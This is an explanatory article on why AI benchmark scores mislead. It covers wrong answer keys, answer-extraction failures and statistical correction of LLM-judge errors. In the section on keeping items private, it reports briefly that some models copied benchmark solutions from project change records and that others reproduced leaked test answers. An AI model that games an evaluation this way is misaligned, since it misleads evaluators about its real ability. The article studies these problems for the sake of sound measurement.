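Here θ is the model's ability and b is the item's difficulty. The function σ rises smoothly from 0 to 1 as ability passes difficulty, and a sets how steep the rise is. For a weak model, P is close to c, which is often the chance of guessing correctly. For a very strong model, P approaches d.

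They fitted this curve to each item twice, once with d fixed at 1, where strong models end up agreeing with the label, and once with d fixed at 0, where strong models end up rejecting it. The test flags an item if the second curve fits the models' answers better.

The test flagged 874 of 19,164 multiple-choice items answered by 114 models. One is about business etiquette in Japan, and its supposedly better answer is that women are expected to take the lead in meetings.

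Among the 200 most suspicious items, excluding those with no single best answer, 95% had a wrong label. Of all 874 flagged items, 81% had either a wrong label or no single best answer. A much simpler method, which counts how many of the ten best models disagree with the label, reached 91.5% on the top 200. In a textbook on AI measurement, Stanford AIMS Lab reports a precision of up to 84% for related statistics, such as whether models that do well on an item also do well on the rest of the test.

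Land and Bikel found that about 3% of unflagged items also had a wrong label or no single best answer. The unflagged group is large, so this amounts to roughly 550 bad items, compared with about 710 among the flagged items. By this count, the test missed over 40% of the bad items.

A flag can also be wrong, because strong models may all reject a correct label if they share a misconception or lack the specialist knowledge an item requires. The reported precision does not fully account for this, because it is based on verdicts from a language model, GPT-5.4, which combined the judgments of several strong models. If those models share a misconception with the models that triggered the flag, the flag will look justified. Land and Bikel made an exception for GPQA, a set of difficult science questions, and treated its labels as correct because checking them requires experts. Auditors can therefore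 use flags to choose which items to check first, but someone who can answer the question has to decide whether the label is wrong.

### What wrong labels do to a corrected score

Label errors matter even more when evaluators use the labels to correct a score, because they then count the label errors as grader errors. Suppose an evaluator tests a perfect grader on 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and the labellers got 5 in each group wrong. The 100 answers labelled "correct" then include 5 incorrect ones. The grader rightly fails those 5, so its sensitivity appears to be 0.95. Its specificity also appears to be 0.95, for the same reason.

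Now suppose that a model's true score is 0.30. The perfect grader reports 0.30, but the evaluator believes that it passes 5% of incorrect answers and fails 5% of correct ones. The usual correction subtracts the supposed false passes and divides by Youden's J, which is 0.95 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.90:

(0.30 − 0.05) / 0.90 = 0.278.

The correction has lowered an accurate score of 0.30 to 0.278, which is 2.2 points too low. It would raise an accurate score of 0.90 to 0.944 and leave 0.50 unchanged. The gap between the models that scored 0.30 and 0.90 would grow from 60 points to nearly 67.

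The error can be much larger if the two groups differ in size. Suppose that only 20 of the 200 answers are correct, and the labels are again wrong for 5% of each group. The 28 answers labeled "correct" then include 19 correct answers and 9 incorrect ones. The grader's sensitivity appears to be 19/28, or 0.68, and its specificity 171/172, or 0.994. The same correction now changes the true score of 0.30 to 0.437.

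Collecting more labels of the same quality makes a wrong result look more precise but doesn't correct it, because the new labels contain the same share of errors.

An error rate of 5% is realistic for a single annotator. Two annotators who each make independent errors on 5% of answers will agree about 90% of the time. Li and colleagues report agreement of 0.88 to 0.92 for VerifyBench, which suggests a similar error rate if the figure is the plain share of matching labels. Their final labels should be more accurate, since a reviewer also checked them. But two annotators may make the same mistake, and a reviewer who sees that they agree has no reason to look more closely.

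Evaluators can find some label errors by rechecking every answer on which the grader and the label disagree. In the first example, this would find all ten. But a real grader sometimes makes the same mistake as the annotators. Checking only disagreements misses these errors and makes the grader look more accurate than it is, so evaluators should also have experts recheck a random sample of the answers on which the grader and the label agree.

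### Keeping items private and replacing them

Even a correct item loses its value if the model or judge under test has seen the answer. OpenAI looked for signs of this in SWE-bench Verified by having GPT-5 question three other models about each task for up to 15 turns. All three could reproduce the gold patch or exact details of the task description for some tasks. Gemini 3 Flash needed only the task's ID.

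Broken items can help reveal such leaks, because ability alone should rarely be enough to pass them. GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI had judged almost impossible. One task's tests required a parameter called edit_only, which the description did not ask for. The model's written reasoning mentioned this parameter and roughly which version of the software had introduced it.

Land and Bikel found a similar sign in a model that scores other models' answers. It agreed with 78% of the labels that their test had flagged as wrong, compared with 38% for similar models. It may have seen the benchmark in training, or its developers may have tuned it too closely to public tests, but we can't tell which from the answers alone.

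OpenAI recommends protecting published test sets with passwords and canary strings, which are distinctive pieces of text that let developers recognize test material and remove it from training data. It also favours tasks that experts write privately. FrontierMath takes this approach and has published only 12 of its 338 problems. However, OpenAI helped to fund the benchmark and has exclusive access to part of it, so it can see some of the problems used to test its own models.

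Secrecy also makes errors harder to find. Outsiders could audit the public tasks of SWE-bench Pro, but not most of FrontierMath. Evaluators can reduce this problem by replacing items regularly and publishing the old ones. But new items alone won't stop answers from leaking during the test. The Decoder's *OpenAI finds roughly 30 percent of popular AI coding test is broken* reports that the evaluation company Artificial Analysis had already dropped SWE-bench Pro because some models copied solutions from the projects' records of past changes.

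### What evaluators now require

Some of these checks are now part of the software that evaluators use. Harbor, a library first developed for the agent benchmark Terminal-Bench, defines a task as an instruction, an environment, tests and a solution. *Harbor Adapters and Harbor-Index* (Shi, Lin and colleagues, 2026) describes how contributors converted more than 80 benchmarks to this format. An automated reviewer, a junior reviewer and a senior reviewer check each conversion. The team also runs the same agent and model on the original and converted benchmarks to see whether the scores match.

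The Center for AI Safety (CAIS) did a similar check, reproducing the scores OpenAI had reported for GPT-5.4 to validate its own setup, according to its *Evaluating AI Progress on SWE-Bench Pro*. Matching scores are good evidence that two setups work alike, but both setups would still include the benchmark's broken tasks.

Shi and colleagues therefore applied stricter requirements to Harbor-Index, a set of difficult tasks chosen from the converted benchmarks. They started with 6,627 tasks and kept the 1,311 that three leading models passed in at most a third of attempts. A language model then checked whether the tests matched the instructions and whether the difficulty was genuine, which left 307. Fourteen people with relevant experience reviewed those, and a panel of three senior reviewers chose 100. At least two senior reviewers read records of agents' attempts at each of these tasks, looking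 for work that had been wrongly accepted or rejected. They repaired faulty tasks where they could and dropped those that stayed broken or became too easy, which left 82.

The human reviewers rejected roughly a third of the hard tasks as broken. All four tasks they received from the GAIA2 benchmark were impossible in the converted version. The grader waited for simulated events that the software never triggered, so every attempt timed out.

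This procedure is better suited to building a test than to measuring how many tasks are broken. The language model removed about 1,000 tasks, some of which may have been sound. Losing sound tasks does little harm if the goal is to find 82 good ones, but counting them as broken would inflate the estimated error rate.

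## How many correct answers are lost because they are not read properly?

Even with a correct answer key, an evaluation can mark a correct answer wrong if it misreads the model's reply. *Scorer Choice in Math Reasoning Evaluation* (2026) reports scores of 18.55%, 78.15% and 96.35% for the same 4,000 replies by Qwen3-8B to competition mathematics problems. Only the program that read and marked the replies differed.

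### Three ways to score zero

A model scores zero when it gets the problem wrong, but a zero can also have one of three other causes:

- The reply contains no final answer. The model may have refused, run out of tokens or argued for two options without choosing one.
- The reply contains a final answer, but the extraction step returns nothing or picks out some other part of the text.
- Extraction returns the final answer, but the comparison with the key fails, for example because the key has 1/2 and the model wrote 0.5.

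To tell these apart, someone has to read a sample of replies and write down the final answer in each, or note that there isn't one. The evaluator can then check whether the extractor returned that answer and, separately, whether the comparison step grades it correctly.

Suppose a model scores zero on 300 of 1,000 problems, and a person reads a random 100 of those replies. Ten contain no answer, 15 contain a correct answer that the extractor missed, 5 contain a correct answer that the comparison rejected, and the other 70 are wrong. At that rate, about 60 of the 300 replies contain correct answers, so the model's score should be about 76%, give or take two points, instead of 70%. A better extractor would recover about 45 of those answers, and a better comparison would recover the other 15. The person should also check the 700 replies that passed for wrong answers.

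Software can separate some of these cases. *Forecasting Future Behavior as a Learning Task* (2026) labels a reply "extraction-failed" if none of its patterns match, and leaves it out of the data. For numerical questions, however, it falls back on the last number anywhere in the answer, so a reply that never reaches a conclusion can still produce a number and look like an ordinary wrong answer.

### One awkward reply

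*Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) gives a real example of a failed comparison. The problem is to find the probability that exactly four of seven islands hold treasure, when each has a one-in-five chance. The answer key is 448/15625. The model answered 0.028672, which is exactly equal, but a program that expected a fraction marked it wrong.

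Suppose the model had put a box around 0.028672, as many models do with a final answer, and then added "or about 3%". The common methods would treat this reply as follows:

| Method | What it takes as the answer | Mark |
|---|---|---|
| Pattern: whatever follows "Answer:" | Nothing | Wrong |
| Pattern: the last number | 3 | Wrong |
| Pattern: the contents of the box, compared as text | 0.028672 | Wrong |
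| The contents of the box, compared symbolically | 0.028672 | Correct |
| A language model as extractor | Probably 0.028672 | Depends on the comparison |
| Asking the model to restate its answer | 0.028672, 448/15625 or 3% | Depends on what it writes |

Fixed patterns take little compute and always give the same result for the same reply, but they work only for formats their author expected. Symbolic comparison converts both answers into mathematical expressions and checks whether they are equal. It cannot help if the extractor has already picked the wrong number. A language model can use the whole reply, but it may also work out its own answer.

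In *Finding Answers in Thought Matters*, Jo, Lee and colleagues (2025) propose the last method in the table, Answer Regeneration. They give the model the original question and its own reply, add "Answer:", and read the short continuation. They also show fixed patterns misreading a multiple-choice reply in which Qwen3-32B boxed the text of an option instead of its letter. One of their five rules found nothing, and another mistook the "C" in a unit of measurement for the chosen letter.

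### What regrading recovered

Hugging Face, a company that hosts openly available models, ran the largest regrading so far, covering all 3,751 models on its ranking, the Open LLM Leaderboard. One of the leaderboard's tests had 1,324 hard mathematics problems. Models had to end their replies with "Final answer is [ANSWER]. I hope it is correct", and many did not. Hugging Face's *Fixing Open LLM Leaderboard with Math-Verify* (2025) describes the company's switch to Math-Verify, a program that recognizes more answer formats and compares answers symbolically.

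The average model gained 61 problems, or 4.66 points, but this average is a poor guide to any particular model. Scores more than doubled for Qwen models and almost tripled for DeepSeek models, which usually box their answers.

Hugging Face did not compare the new grades with human grades, so the increase does not prove that every newly accepted answer was right. In Hugging Face's table of repaired examples, Math-Verify reads a boxed 41 as 4, though this may be a misprint. Math-Verify also accepts 0.333333 for 1/3, which some teachers would mark wrong.

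Still, other evidence suggests that rule-based programs mostly err by rejecting correct answers. *Checking the Checkers* (2026), a review of this research, reports that on mathematics they accept an average of 86% to 93% of correct answers and very few wrong ones. A model that solved 80% of the problems would then score between 69% and 74%. On general science questions, the share of correct answers accepted falls to between 35% and 58%, and the same model would score between 28% and 46%.

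In the Qwen3 comparison, the lowest score came from a program that looked for "Answer:" near the end of the reply, as the prompt had requested, and compared the result with the key as text. Qwen3 had been trained to box its answers, so looking in the box as well added 59.6 points. Switching to Math-Verify added another 18.2, mostly from equivalent answers such as 2√2 where the key had √8.

This split depends on the order of the repairs. The original program would not find a boxed 0.5, and would not accept it as matching the key 1/2 even if it did. Such cases count only toward the 18.2 points, so the original program must have failed to find more correct answers than the 59.6 points suggest. The general explanation still fits the results on AIME 2024, a competition in which every answer is a whole number. Looking in the box raised the score from 5.00% to 73.33%, and Math-Verify then raised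 it only to 75.83%.

### The language gap on MGSM

Extraction errors can also create a pattern that looks like a finding about models. MGSM consists of 250 school mathematics problems in English and ten other languages. With a widely used scoring program, GPT-5 scored 97.6% in English and 80.0% in French, which suggested that it reasoned less well in French. Peter, Vilar and colleagues (2025), in *Mind the Gap... or Not?*, found errors in both the translations and the extraction. They repaired each separately and then together, with these results for GPT-5 in French:

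| | Original questions | Corrected questions |
|---|---|---|
| Original extraction | 80.0% | 88.0% |
| Repaired extraction | 90.0% | 98.4% |

French can write two thousand as 2.000, which the original program read as 2. In Bengali, the main problem was that Gemma 3 27B often used Bengali digits. Fixing only the answer extraction raised its Bengali score from 45.2% to 86.4%. One translation error was a German question that asked how many girls were in the scouts, when the English original asked how many were not.

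With both repairs, GPT-5 scored 99.6% in English, and the gap between English and French shrank from 17.6 points to 1.2. The extraction repair is good evidence that much of the original gap was an artifact, but the corrected questions are weaker evidence that no gap remains. Peter and colleagues looked for questions that most strong models failed, then retranslated or reworded them until models could solve them. This pushes scores towards 100% in every language, which leaves little room for a gap to show. The smaller model GPT OSS 20B still scored only 81.2% in Swahili, compared with 99.6% in English.

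### How extractors compare with human readers

*Right Answer, Wrong Score* (Molfese, Moroni et al., 2025) gave 50 multiple-choice questions to five small models with four kinds of prompt. Four people read the 1,000 replies and recorded the option chosen or "no valid answer". The table shows how well two extraction methods agreed with the human readers, and how well the readers agreed with each other, using Cohen's kappa (0 is the agreement expected by chance and 100 is perfect agreement).

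| Prompt | 18 fixed patterns | Model trained to extract answers | Human readers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 90.7 | 95.8 | 98.2 |
| Reason first, then answer | 84.3 | 89.7 | 97.0 |
| Answer in a fixed format | 97.9 | 98.4 | 98.7 |
| Worked examples first | 97.3 | 97.3 | 100.0 |

The extraction model, xFinder-Llama, was at least as good as the patterns throughout, but both did worst when the tested models reasoned before answering. Requiring a fixed format nearly solves the extraction problem, but on science and mathematics questions the models scored about five points lower with the required format than when they could answer freely. A strict format may therefore reduce extraction errors while also lowering the model's performance. The models had at most eight billion parameters, and larger ones may follow a format more easily while reasoning.

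Jo and colleagues tested restated answers on larger models. Qwen3-32B scored 82.1% on MMLU with the best fixed rule and 87.1% with restating. They also read 300 replies on which the two methods disagreed, and the restated answer matched the human reading far more often than the rule did.

Some of the gain could come from replies that had no answer to extract. Jo and colleagues stopped every reply at 4,096 tokens, which left 2.8% of Qwen3-32B's replies unfinished. Restating makes the model commit to an answer to these questions. The best rule had already given credit for 37.1% of the unfinished replies, so restating could gain at most 1.8 points from the rest, and at least 3.2 of the 5.0 points came from finished replies. For R1-Llama-8B, however, 6.7% of replies were unfinished, enough to account for its whole gain of 4.0 points.

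A different model that restates the tested model's answers can also add ability that the tested model lacks. When Qwen3-8B restated R1-Llama-8B's answers, the score rose from 68.8% to 72.5%. When a much weaker model with one billion parameters restated them, the score was 67.5%. Jo and colleagues recommend that the tested model restate its own answers.

### Does the wording of the prompt matter as much as it seems?

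Many studies have found that small changes in a prompt's wording cause large changes in a model's score. Hua, Tang and colleagues (2025), in *Flaw or Artifact?*, argue that rigid scoring causes much of this effect. They tested seven models on six benchmarks with 12 versions of the prompt. On ARC-Challenge, a set of school science questions, Gemma-2's accuracy ranged from 25% to 90%, with a standard deviation of 28 points. When an LLM judge marked the written replies, the standard deviation fell to half a point. The ranking of four open models also became more consistent across prompts, with the average correlation rising from 0.30 to 0.92.

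For multiple-choice questions, though, the rigid method compared the probabilities that the model assigned to the possible answers, without reading its replies. The result on ARC-Challenge is therefore strong evidence against scoring by probabilities, but it doesn't show how much variation comes from poor answer extraction. On the mathematics benchmark MATH, where the rigid method used symbolic comparison, rankings were about equally stable with either method, so an LLM judge isn't necessary if the rules are good enough.

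Human marks also show that some sensitivity to the prompt is real. On 27% of the questions people checked (48% on GPQA), at least one version of the prompt changed whether the model's answer was correct. The average score can stay almost constant while individual answers change, because gains on some questions offset losses on others.

Bellibatlu, Raff and Zhang (2026), in *JudgeSense*, reply that an LLM judge may be sensitive to wording too. They gave 25 judges two versions of the instructions for each of 880 items. Rewording reduced agreement on all four tasks, even after they allowed for inconsistent verdicts under identical instructions. This is a good reason to test the judge, but it does not explain the earlier result, because Hua and colleagues varied the tested model's prompt and kept the judge's instructions fixed. A sensitive judge might have made all of their scores too high or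 too low, but it would not have made them look stable.

*Brittlebench* (Romanou, Ibrahim and colleagues, 2026) provides stronger counter-evidence. Across six multiple-choice benchmarks, the most harmful typo or spacing change lowered Claude Opus 4.5's accuracy by 6.5 points on average, and GPT-5's by 9.3. The most harmful paraphrase lowered Opus's accuracy by only 0.4 points, but GPT-5's by 5.7. These figures are probably somewhat too high, because Romanou and colleagues picked the worst result in each group from single runs. They also asked for only the letter of the answer, so some losses may be formatting failures. Rigid scoring explains much of the reported sensitivity to prompt templates, but there is less reason to think it explains the effect of garbled questions, because a typo, unlike a change in the answer format, can make a question harder to understand.

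### Credit for an answer the model never gave

A lenient extractor may return an answer when the reply has no valid one. In one reply that Molfese and colleagues read, the model explained that most Venus figurines come from Europe and then wrote "Answer: B. Africa". The human readers labelled such replies "no valid answer", but xFinder often returned an option.

To test this weakness, the team had another language model write faulty replies. Some gave a final answer that contradicted their reasoning, and others argued for several options. These are known-answer items for an extractor, which should output "no valid answer" for each. xFinder did so for only 1.3% of the contradictory replies and 3.3% of those that argued for several options.

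These low figures do not measure how much xFinder inflates scores, because real replies contradict themselves less often and an extractor that picks the wrong option gives the model no credit. Evaluators could also reasonably decide that the last stated answer counts, whatever the reasoning. An extractor that resolves the conflict by answering the question itself is a greater danger. Molfese and colleagues found that this can happen when the reply contains no intended answer. Evaluators can check for it by running the extractor on a few replies with the conclusion deleted.

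Comparison can also be too lenient. *Checking the Checkers* describes a program that accepts answers off by one whenever the key is 10,000 or more, so it would pass 20,001 for 20,000. *Hybrid Reinforcement* (2025) found that OpenAI's o3, used as a grader, gave credit for sets that were only partly correct. It also found that Math-Verify had trouble with answers made of several ranges.

In the treasure-island study, a rule-based program rejected 52 correct answers out of 500 and accepted no wrong ones, which made the score 10.4 points too low. A language model grading the same benchmark rejected 81 correct answers and accepted 168 wrong ones, which made the score 17.4 points too high.

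### When to repair and when to correct

Evaluators first need to decide whether the format is part of what they are testing. If another program will use the model's output, a missing "Answer:" may be a real failure. Hugging Face wanted to know how good the models were at mathematics, so it had reason to accept other formats. Evaluators interested in both mathematical ability and formatting can report two scores.

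If the format is not part of the test and the replies are still available, it is usually best to repair the program and regrade every model. The same fault affects models very differently, and it can even affect one model differently after further training. The group that compared the three scoring programs had trained Qwen3-8B to give shorter replies, which also changed how it wrote its answers:

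| Scoring program | Before training | After training |
|---|---|---|
| Looks for "Answer:", compares text | 18.55% | 84.97% |
| Also looks in the box, compares text | 78.15% | 85.70% |
| Math-Verify | 96.35% | 93.00% |

Training seems to have raised the score by 66 points, raised it by 8 or lowered it by 3, depending on the grading program. Even the 3-point loss, which came from Math-Verify, was misleading. After training, the model often gave its answer after "Answer:" without a box, and Math-Verify missed some of these. A second pass that looked for them added 3.2 points to the score after training but at most 0.7 to the score before, so the real change was probably a loss of less than one point. The second pass can be too lenient, because it accepts a reply if either the box or the "Answer:" line is correct, which gives a model two chances if it gives two different answers.

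Correcting the trained model's score with the error rate from the original model would have failed here. If Math-Verify's 96.35% was right and the middle program accepted no wrong answers, the middle program's sensitivity before training was 78.15/96.35, or 0.81. Dividing its score after training by that sensitivity gives 85.70/0.81, or about 106%, which is impossible. The program recognized a larger share of the model's correct answers after training, so the old error rate no longer applied.

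Adding more patterns for reading answers stops helping once the remaining cases are unclear even to people. *AutoVerifier* (2026) uses rules for clear comparisons and leaves the rest to a language model. A check of 80 remaining disagreements between the program and the labels found 27 errors by the program and 53 cases with doubtful labels or ambiguous answers.

Statistical correction is useful for the grader errors that remain after the repairs. It needs a fresh random sample of hand-marked replies from each model, because the repairs change the error rates and the new rules would look too accurate if tested on the replies used to write them.

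## How can a score be corrected for a grader's known error rates?

An evaluator who knows how often a grader makes each kind of mistake can correct the score with one line of algebra. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate those rates from a limited number of human labels, which makes the corrected score much less certain than the raw one. The best way to use the labels depends on how the evaluator collected them.

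### Working back from the marks

Let θ be the model's true accuracy, the share of its answers that are correct, and let p be the share that the grader marks correct. A grader with sensitivity q₁ and specificity q₀ passes a share q₁ of the correct answers and a share 1 − q₀ of the incorrect ones, so

p = θq₁ + (1 − θ)(1 − q₀).

Collecting the terms in θ gives a straight line:

p = (1 − q₀) + (q₀ + q₁ − 1)θ.

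For the LLM judge in the earlier example, with a sensitivity of 0.9 and a specificity of 0.7, the line is p = 0.3 + 0.6θ. A model that gets every question wrong still scores 0.3, and a perfect model scores only 0.9. The slope, 0.6, is Youden's J. Solving for θ gives

θ = (p + q₀ − 1) / (q₀ + q₁ − 1).

Suppose this judge marks 480 of 1,000 answers correct. The model's estimated accuracy is then (0.48 + 0.7 − 1) / 0.6 = 0.18 / 0.6 = 0.30. This matches the judge's marks: if 300 answers are in fact correct, the judge passes 270 of them and 210 of the 700 incorrect answers, for a total of 480.

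This is the Rogan-Gladen correction, from *Estimating prevalence from the results of a screening test*, where θ is the share of people who have a disease. It fails when J is zero, because the line is then flat, so every model gets the same score.

The formula can also give impossible results, like the 106% for Qwen3-8B after training. If the judge in this example passed only 25% of a model's answers, the corrected accuracy would be −0.08. Lee and colleagues' code replaces such values with 0 or 1. Evaluators should look at the original value first, since it may mean the error rates are wrong. A true specificity of 0.75 instead of 0.7 would be enough to explain the −0.08.

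### Where the uncertainty comes from

Suppose the evaluator estimates the judge's error rates from 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers, and the judge passes 90 of the first group and 30 of the second. The variance of the corrected score is approximately

Var(θ̂) = [ p(1 − p)/n + (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ + θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ ] / (q₀ + q₁ − 1)².

Here θ̂ is the estimate of θ, n is the number of test answers, and m₀ and m₁ are the numbers of incorrect and correct answers in the calibration set. The formula assumes that the test and calibration answers are separate samples. With 1,000 test answers, the three terms in the numerator are:

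| Source of uncertainty | Term | Value | Share of the total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Which answers are in the test set | p(1 − p)/n | 0.00025 | 18% |
| The judge's specificity | (1 − θ)² · q₀(1 − q₀)/m₀ | 0.00103 | 76% |
| The judge's sensitivity | θ² · q₁(1 − q₁)/m₁ | 0.00008 | 6% |

They add up to 0.00136. Dividing by 0.6² gives a variance of 0.0038, and 1.96 times its square root gives a 95% margin of ±0.12. The corrected score is 0.30 ± 0.12, while the raw score is 0.48 ± 0.03. The raw interval is a quarter as wide, but it runs from 0.45 to 0.51 and does not contain the true value.

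Most of that uncertainty comes from the specificity estimate, because 70% of this model's answers are incorrect and because a rate near 0.7 varies more from sample to sample than a rate near 0.9. If the judge had passed 35 of the 100 incorrect calibration answers instead of 30, which could easily happen by chance, the corrected score would have been 0.24 instead of 0.30. If it had passed 85 of the 100 correct ones instead of 90, the corrected score would have been 0.33.

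Grading more test answers with the judge would barely help, since even an unlimited number would leave a margin of ±0.11. More labels would help more, but even if the evaluator knew the error rates exactly, dividing by J would widen the raw score's margin from ±0.03 to ±0.05. The division widens the margin further with weaker judges, and *Bias and Uncertainty in LLM-as-a-Judge Estimation* (2026) finds that corrected estimates can degrade sharply as J falls.

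The simple formula understates the uncertainty when the calibration set is small. If a judge passes all of 20 correct answers, the formula sets the judge's sensitivity to exactly 1, with no uncertainty. Lee and colleagues adjust the interval by adding one imaginary pass and one imaginary failure to each group of calibration answers, adding about two of each to the test answers, and slightly shifting the centre. In the example, the adjusted interval runs from 0.17 to 0.41, compared with 0.18 to 0.42 for the simple formula.

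### Which answers should people label?

An evaluator who can afford 200 labels does not have to split them evenly between correct and incorrect answers. Minimizing the variance formula gives the best ratio:

m₀/m₁ = [(1 − θ)/θ] · √[ q₀(1 − q₀) / (q₁(1 − q₁)) ].

In the example, this means about 156 incorrect and 44 correct answers, which lowers the margin from ±0.120 to ±0.108. The rule that Lee and colleagues propose is easier to apply:

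m₀/m₁ ≈ (1/p − 1) · √[ (1 − q₀)/(1 − q₁) ].

The approximation uses the raw score and rough error rates from a pilot of about ten labels of each kind. It assumes that sensitivity and specificity are both close to 1. For this judge, it gives 130 incorrect and 70 correct answers and a margin of ±0.111, so it loses little precision even though the judge's specificity is only 0.7.

Nobody knows whether an answer is correct until someone has graded it, so an evaluator who wants 156 incorrect answers may have to pay for extra labels and discard some of them. A random sample of the model's answers avoids this and is often nearly as good. The first factor in the exact formula is the ratio of incorrect to correct answers, which a random sample reproduces on average. In the example, 200 random answers would include about 140 incorrect and 60 correct ones, for a margin of ±0.109. Choosing how many of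 each to include is more useful when the judge is much more reliable on correct answers than on incorrect ones, or the reverse.

Evaluators should not use the judge's marks to choose which answers to label and then calculate sensitivity and specificity in the usual way. If they mostly label answers that the judge failed, the sample will contain too many wrong rejections, and the judge's sensitivity will look too low.

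### Tests of the correction

Lee and colleagues tested the method in a simulation with the same judge, 1,000 test answers and 200 calibration answers. They tried 21 values of true accuracy from 0 to 1 and repeated each case 10,000 times. The 95% interval around the raw score almost never contained the true accuracy, except at a few values where the judge's two kinds of error nearly cancelled. The corrected interval contained it close to 95% of the time at every value. This confirms the mathematics but doesn't test the method's assumption that the judge has the same error rates on both sets of answers, because the simulation made them the same.

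Lee and colleagues' second test used real votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where users compare replies from two anonymous models and choose the better one. Here, θ is a model's win rate, the share of comparisons in which users preferred its reply. GPT-4.1-mini judged the same pairs of replies. For each of six older models, they randomly split the votes 100 times, using 10% for calibration and the rest as the test set. The correction removed most of the bias for all six. Its 95% intervals contained the true win rate in 95% to 99% of the splits, but they were 18 to 27 percentage points wide.

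Random splits are a favourable test because they give the calibration and test sets nearly the same mix of wins and losses. Evaluators who reuse an old calibration set cannot assume that the mixes will match.

The correction had mixed effects on the ranking of the six models. With Gemini-3-Flash as the judge, the raw scores always put one pair of models in the wrong order, while the corrected scores gave the right ranking in 37% of splits. With Claude Haiku 4.5, the share of correct rankings rose from 7% to 40%, but with GPT-4.1 it fell from 86% to 46%. GPT-4.1's raw ranking was already mostly right, and the small calibration set added enough noise to swap models with similar scores. When Lee and colleagues used 40% of the votes for calibration, the correction raised GPT-4.1's share of correct rankings too, from 61% to 75%.

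If a judge has the same error rates for every model, correcting with those rates cannot change the ranking, because the formula applies the same linear function to every score. The persistent mistake in the Gemini-3-Flash ranking therefore suggests that this judge's error rates differed between models.

The same approach works for grades with more than two levels. Instead of sensitivity and specificity, the evaluator estimates how often the judge gives each possible grade to answers that deserve a particular grade, and then solves the resulting equations. Lee and colleagues simulated 1,000 papers with six possible review scores and a judge that favoured the middle ones. The judge rated 312 papers "weak accept" on average, when 250 deserved it, and the correction brought this down to 265. But the corrected figure varied about five times as much between repetitions as the uncorrected one. Six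 grades require 30 separate error rates, and the simulation had only 200 labels to estimate them.

### Subtracting the average error

Prediction-powered inference (PPI) does not use sensitivity or specificity. Instead, the evaluator takes the difference between the true accuracy and the judge's pass rate in the calibration set, which is the average error, and adds it to the judge's score on the test set:

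θ̂ = p + (true accuracy in the calibration set − judge's pass rate in the calibration set).

Suppose people label 200 randomly chosen answers from the model and find 60 correct and 140 incorrect. The judge passes 54 of the correct answers and 42 of the incorrect ones, a total of 96, or 48%. The true accuracy in this sample is 30%, so the average error is −18 percentage points, and the corrected score is 0.48 − 0.18 = 0.30.

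The variance is

Var(θ̂) = p(1 − p)/n + [ e − (p − θ)² ]/m,

where m is the number of labelled answers and e is the share of all answers that the judge marks wrongly. The first term is the uncertainty in the judge's score on the test set, and the second is the uncertainty in the average error. In the example, e is 24%, and the margin is ±0.070. With the same 200 random labels, the Rogan-Gladen margin is ±0.109.

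Rogan-Gladen does worse because it uses the labels only to estimate the judge's error rates. It does not use the direct evidence of the model's accuracy, which is that 60 of the 200 randomly chosen answers were correct.

But the human labels alone would give 0.30 with a margin of ±0.064. Plain PPI is slightly worse here than ignoring the judge, because it gives the judge's marks too much weight.

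### Giving the judge less weight

PPI++ fixes this with an adjustable weight, λ. It starts from the human labels and uses the judge only to correct for an unrepresentative sample:

θ̂ = true accuracy in the calibration set + λ × (judge's pass rate in the test set − judge's pass rate in the calibration set).

If the judge passes a larger share of the test answers than of the calibration answers, the test answers are probably somewhat better, so the estimate goes up. This is plain PPI when λ is 1, and the estimate uses only the human labels when λ is 0.

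The best value of λ depends on how well the judge's verdict predicts whether an answer is correct. Of every 100 answers in the example, the judge passes 48, of which 27 are correct, and fails 52, of which 3 are correct. A passed answer therefore has a 56% chance of being correct, compared with 6% for a failed one. Each extra pass raises the expected number of correct answers by about half, which suggests a λ of about 0.5. The best value is a little lower, 0.42, because the judge's pass rate on the 1,000 test answers is uncertain.

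With that weight, the margin falls to ±0.055. Without a judge, the evaluator would need about 268 labels instead of 200 to get the same precision. In practice, the evaluator has to estimate λ from the data, so the gain may be smaller when there are few labels.

### When the calibration set has the wrong mix

PPI and PPI++ assume that the judge's average error is the same in the calibration set as in the test set. This assumption can fail even if the judge's sensitivity and specificity are the same in both sets, because the average error also depends on the proportion of correct answers.

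Suppose the evaluator deliberately collects 100 correct and 100 incorrect answers. The judge passes 90 of the correct ones and 30 of the incorrect ones, or 60% of the set. True accuracy in this set is 50%, so the judge's score appears to be only 10 points too high. Plain PPI subtracts those 10 points from the test score of 0.48 and gives 0.38, although the true accuracy is 0.30.

PPI++ does even worse. It gives more weight to the human labels, and half of those are "correct" only because the evaluator chose them that way. With λ re-estimated from this calibration set, the result is about 0.44. Rogan-Gladen still gives 0.30, because it considers correct and incorrect answers separately and ignores how many there are of each. The table compares the methods for 1,000 test answers and 200 labels:

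| Method | Estimate from a random sample (30% correct) | 95% margin with that sample | Estimate from a balanced set (50% correct) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Judge's raw score | 0.48 | ±0.031 | 0.48 |
| Human labels only | 0.30 | ±0.064 | 0.50 |
| PPI | 0.30 | ±0.070 | 0.38 |
| PPI++ | 0.30 | ±0.055 | 0.44 |
| Rogan-Gladen | 0.30 | ±0.109 | 0.30 |

A larger balanced set would not help. It would narrow the interval around 0.38 or 0.44 without moving either estimate closer to 0.30.

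In another simulation, Lee and colleagues kept the true accuracy of the test answers at 0.5 and varied the true accuracy of the calibration answers from 0.25 to 0.75. Rogan-Gladen remained unbiased throughout, while plain PPI and the other corrections they compared were biased whenever the two accuracies differed. By the PPI formula, the plain PPI estimate would range from 0.40 to 0.60.

Evaluators can check for this problem before they choose a method. In the example, the judge passes 60% of the 200 answers in the balanced calibration set and 48% of the 1,000 answers in the test set. With sets this large, a 12-point gap would rarely arise by chance. The sets could differ in their mix of answers or in the judge's error rates, and evaluators cannot tell which from the pass rates alone.

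### The case for PPI++

In *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation*, Chen, Lu and colleagues (2026) compare these methods when the calibration answers are drawn at random. They prove that in large samples, plain PPI has a lower variance than Rogan-Gladen for any judge that is better than chance but not perfect. PPI++ with the best λ has the lowest variance possible without further assumptions.

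The proof also covers maximum likelihood, which estimates sensitivity, specificity and θ together from all the data. In large samples, it matches the precision of PPI++. An evaluator can therefore model the judge's error rates without losing precision, as long as the method also uses the share of correct answers in the random sample.

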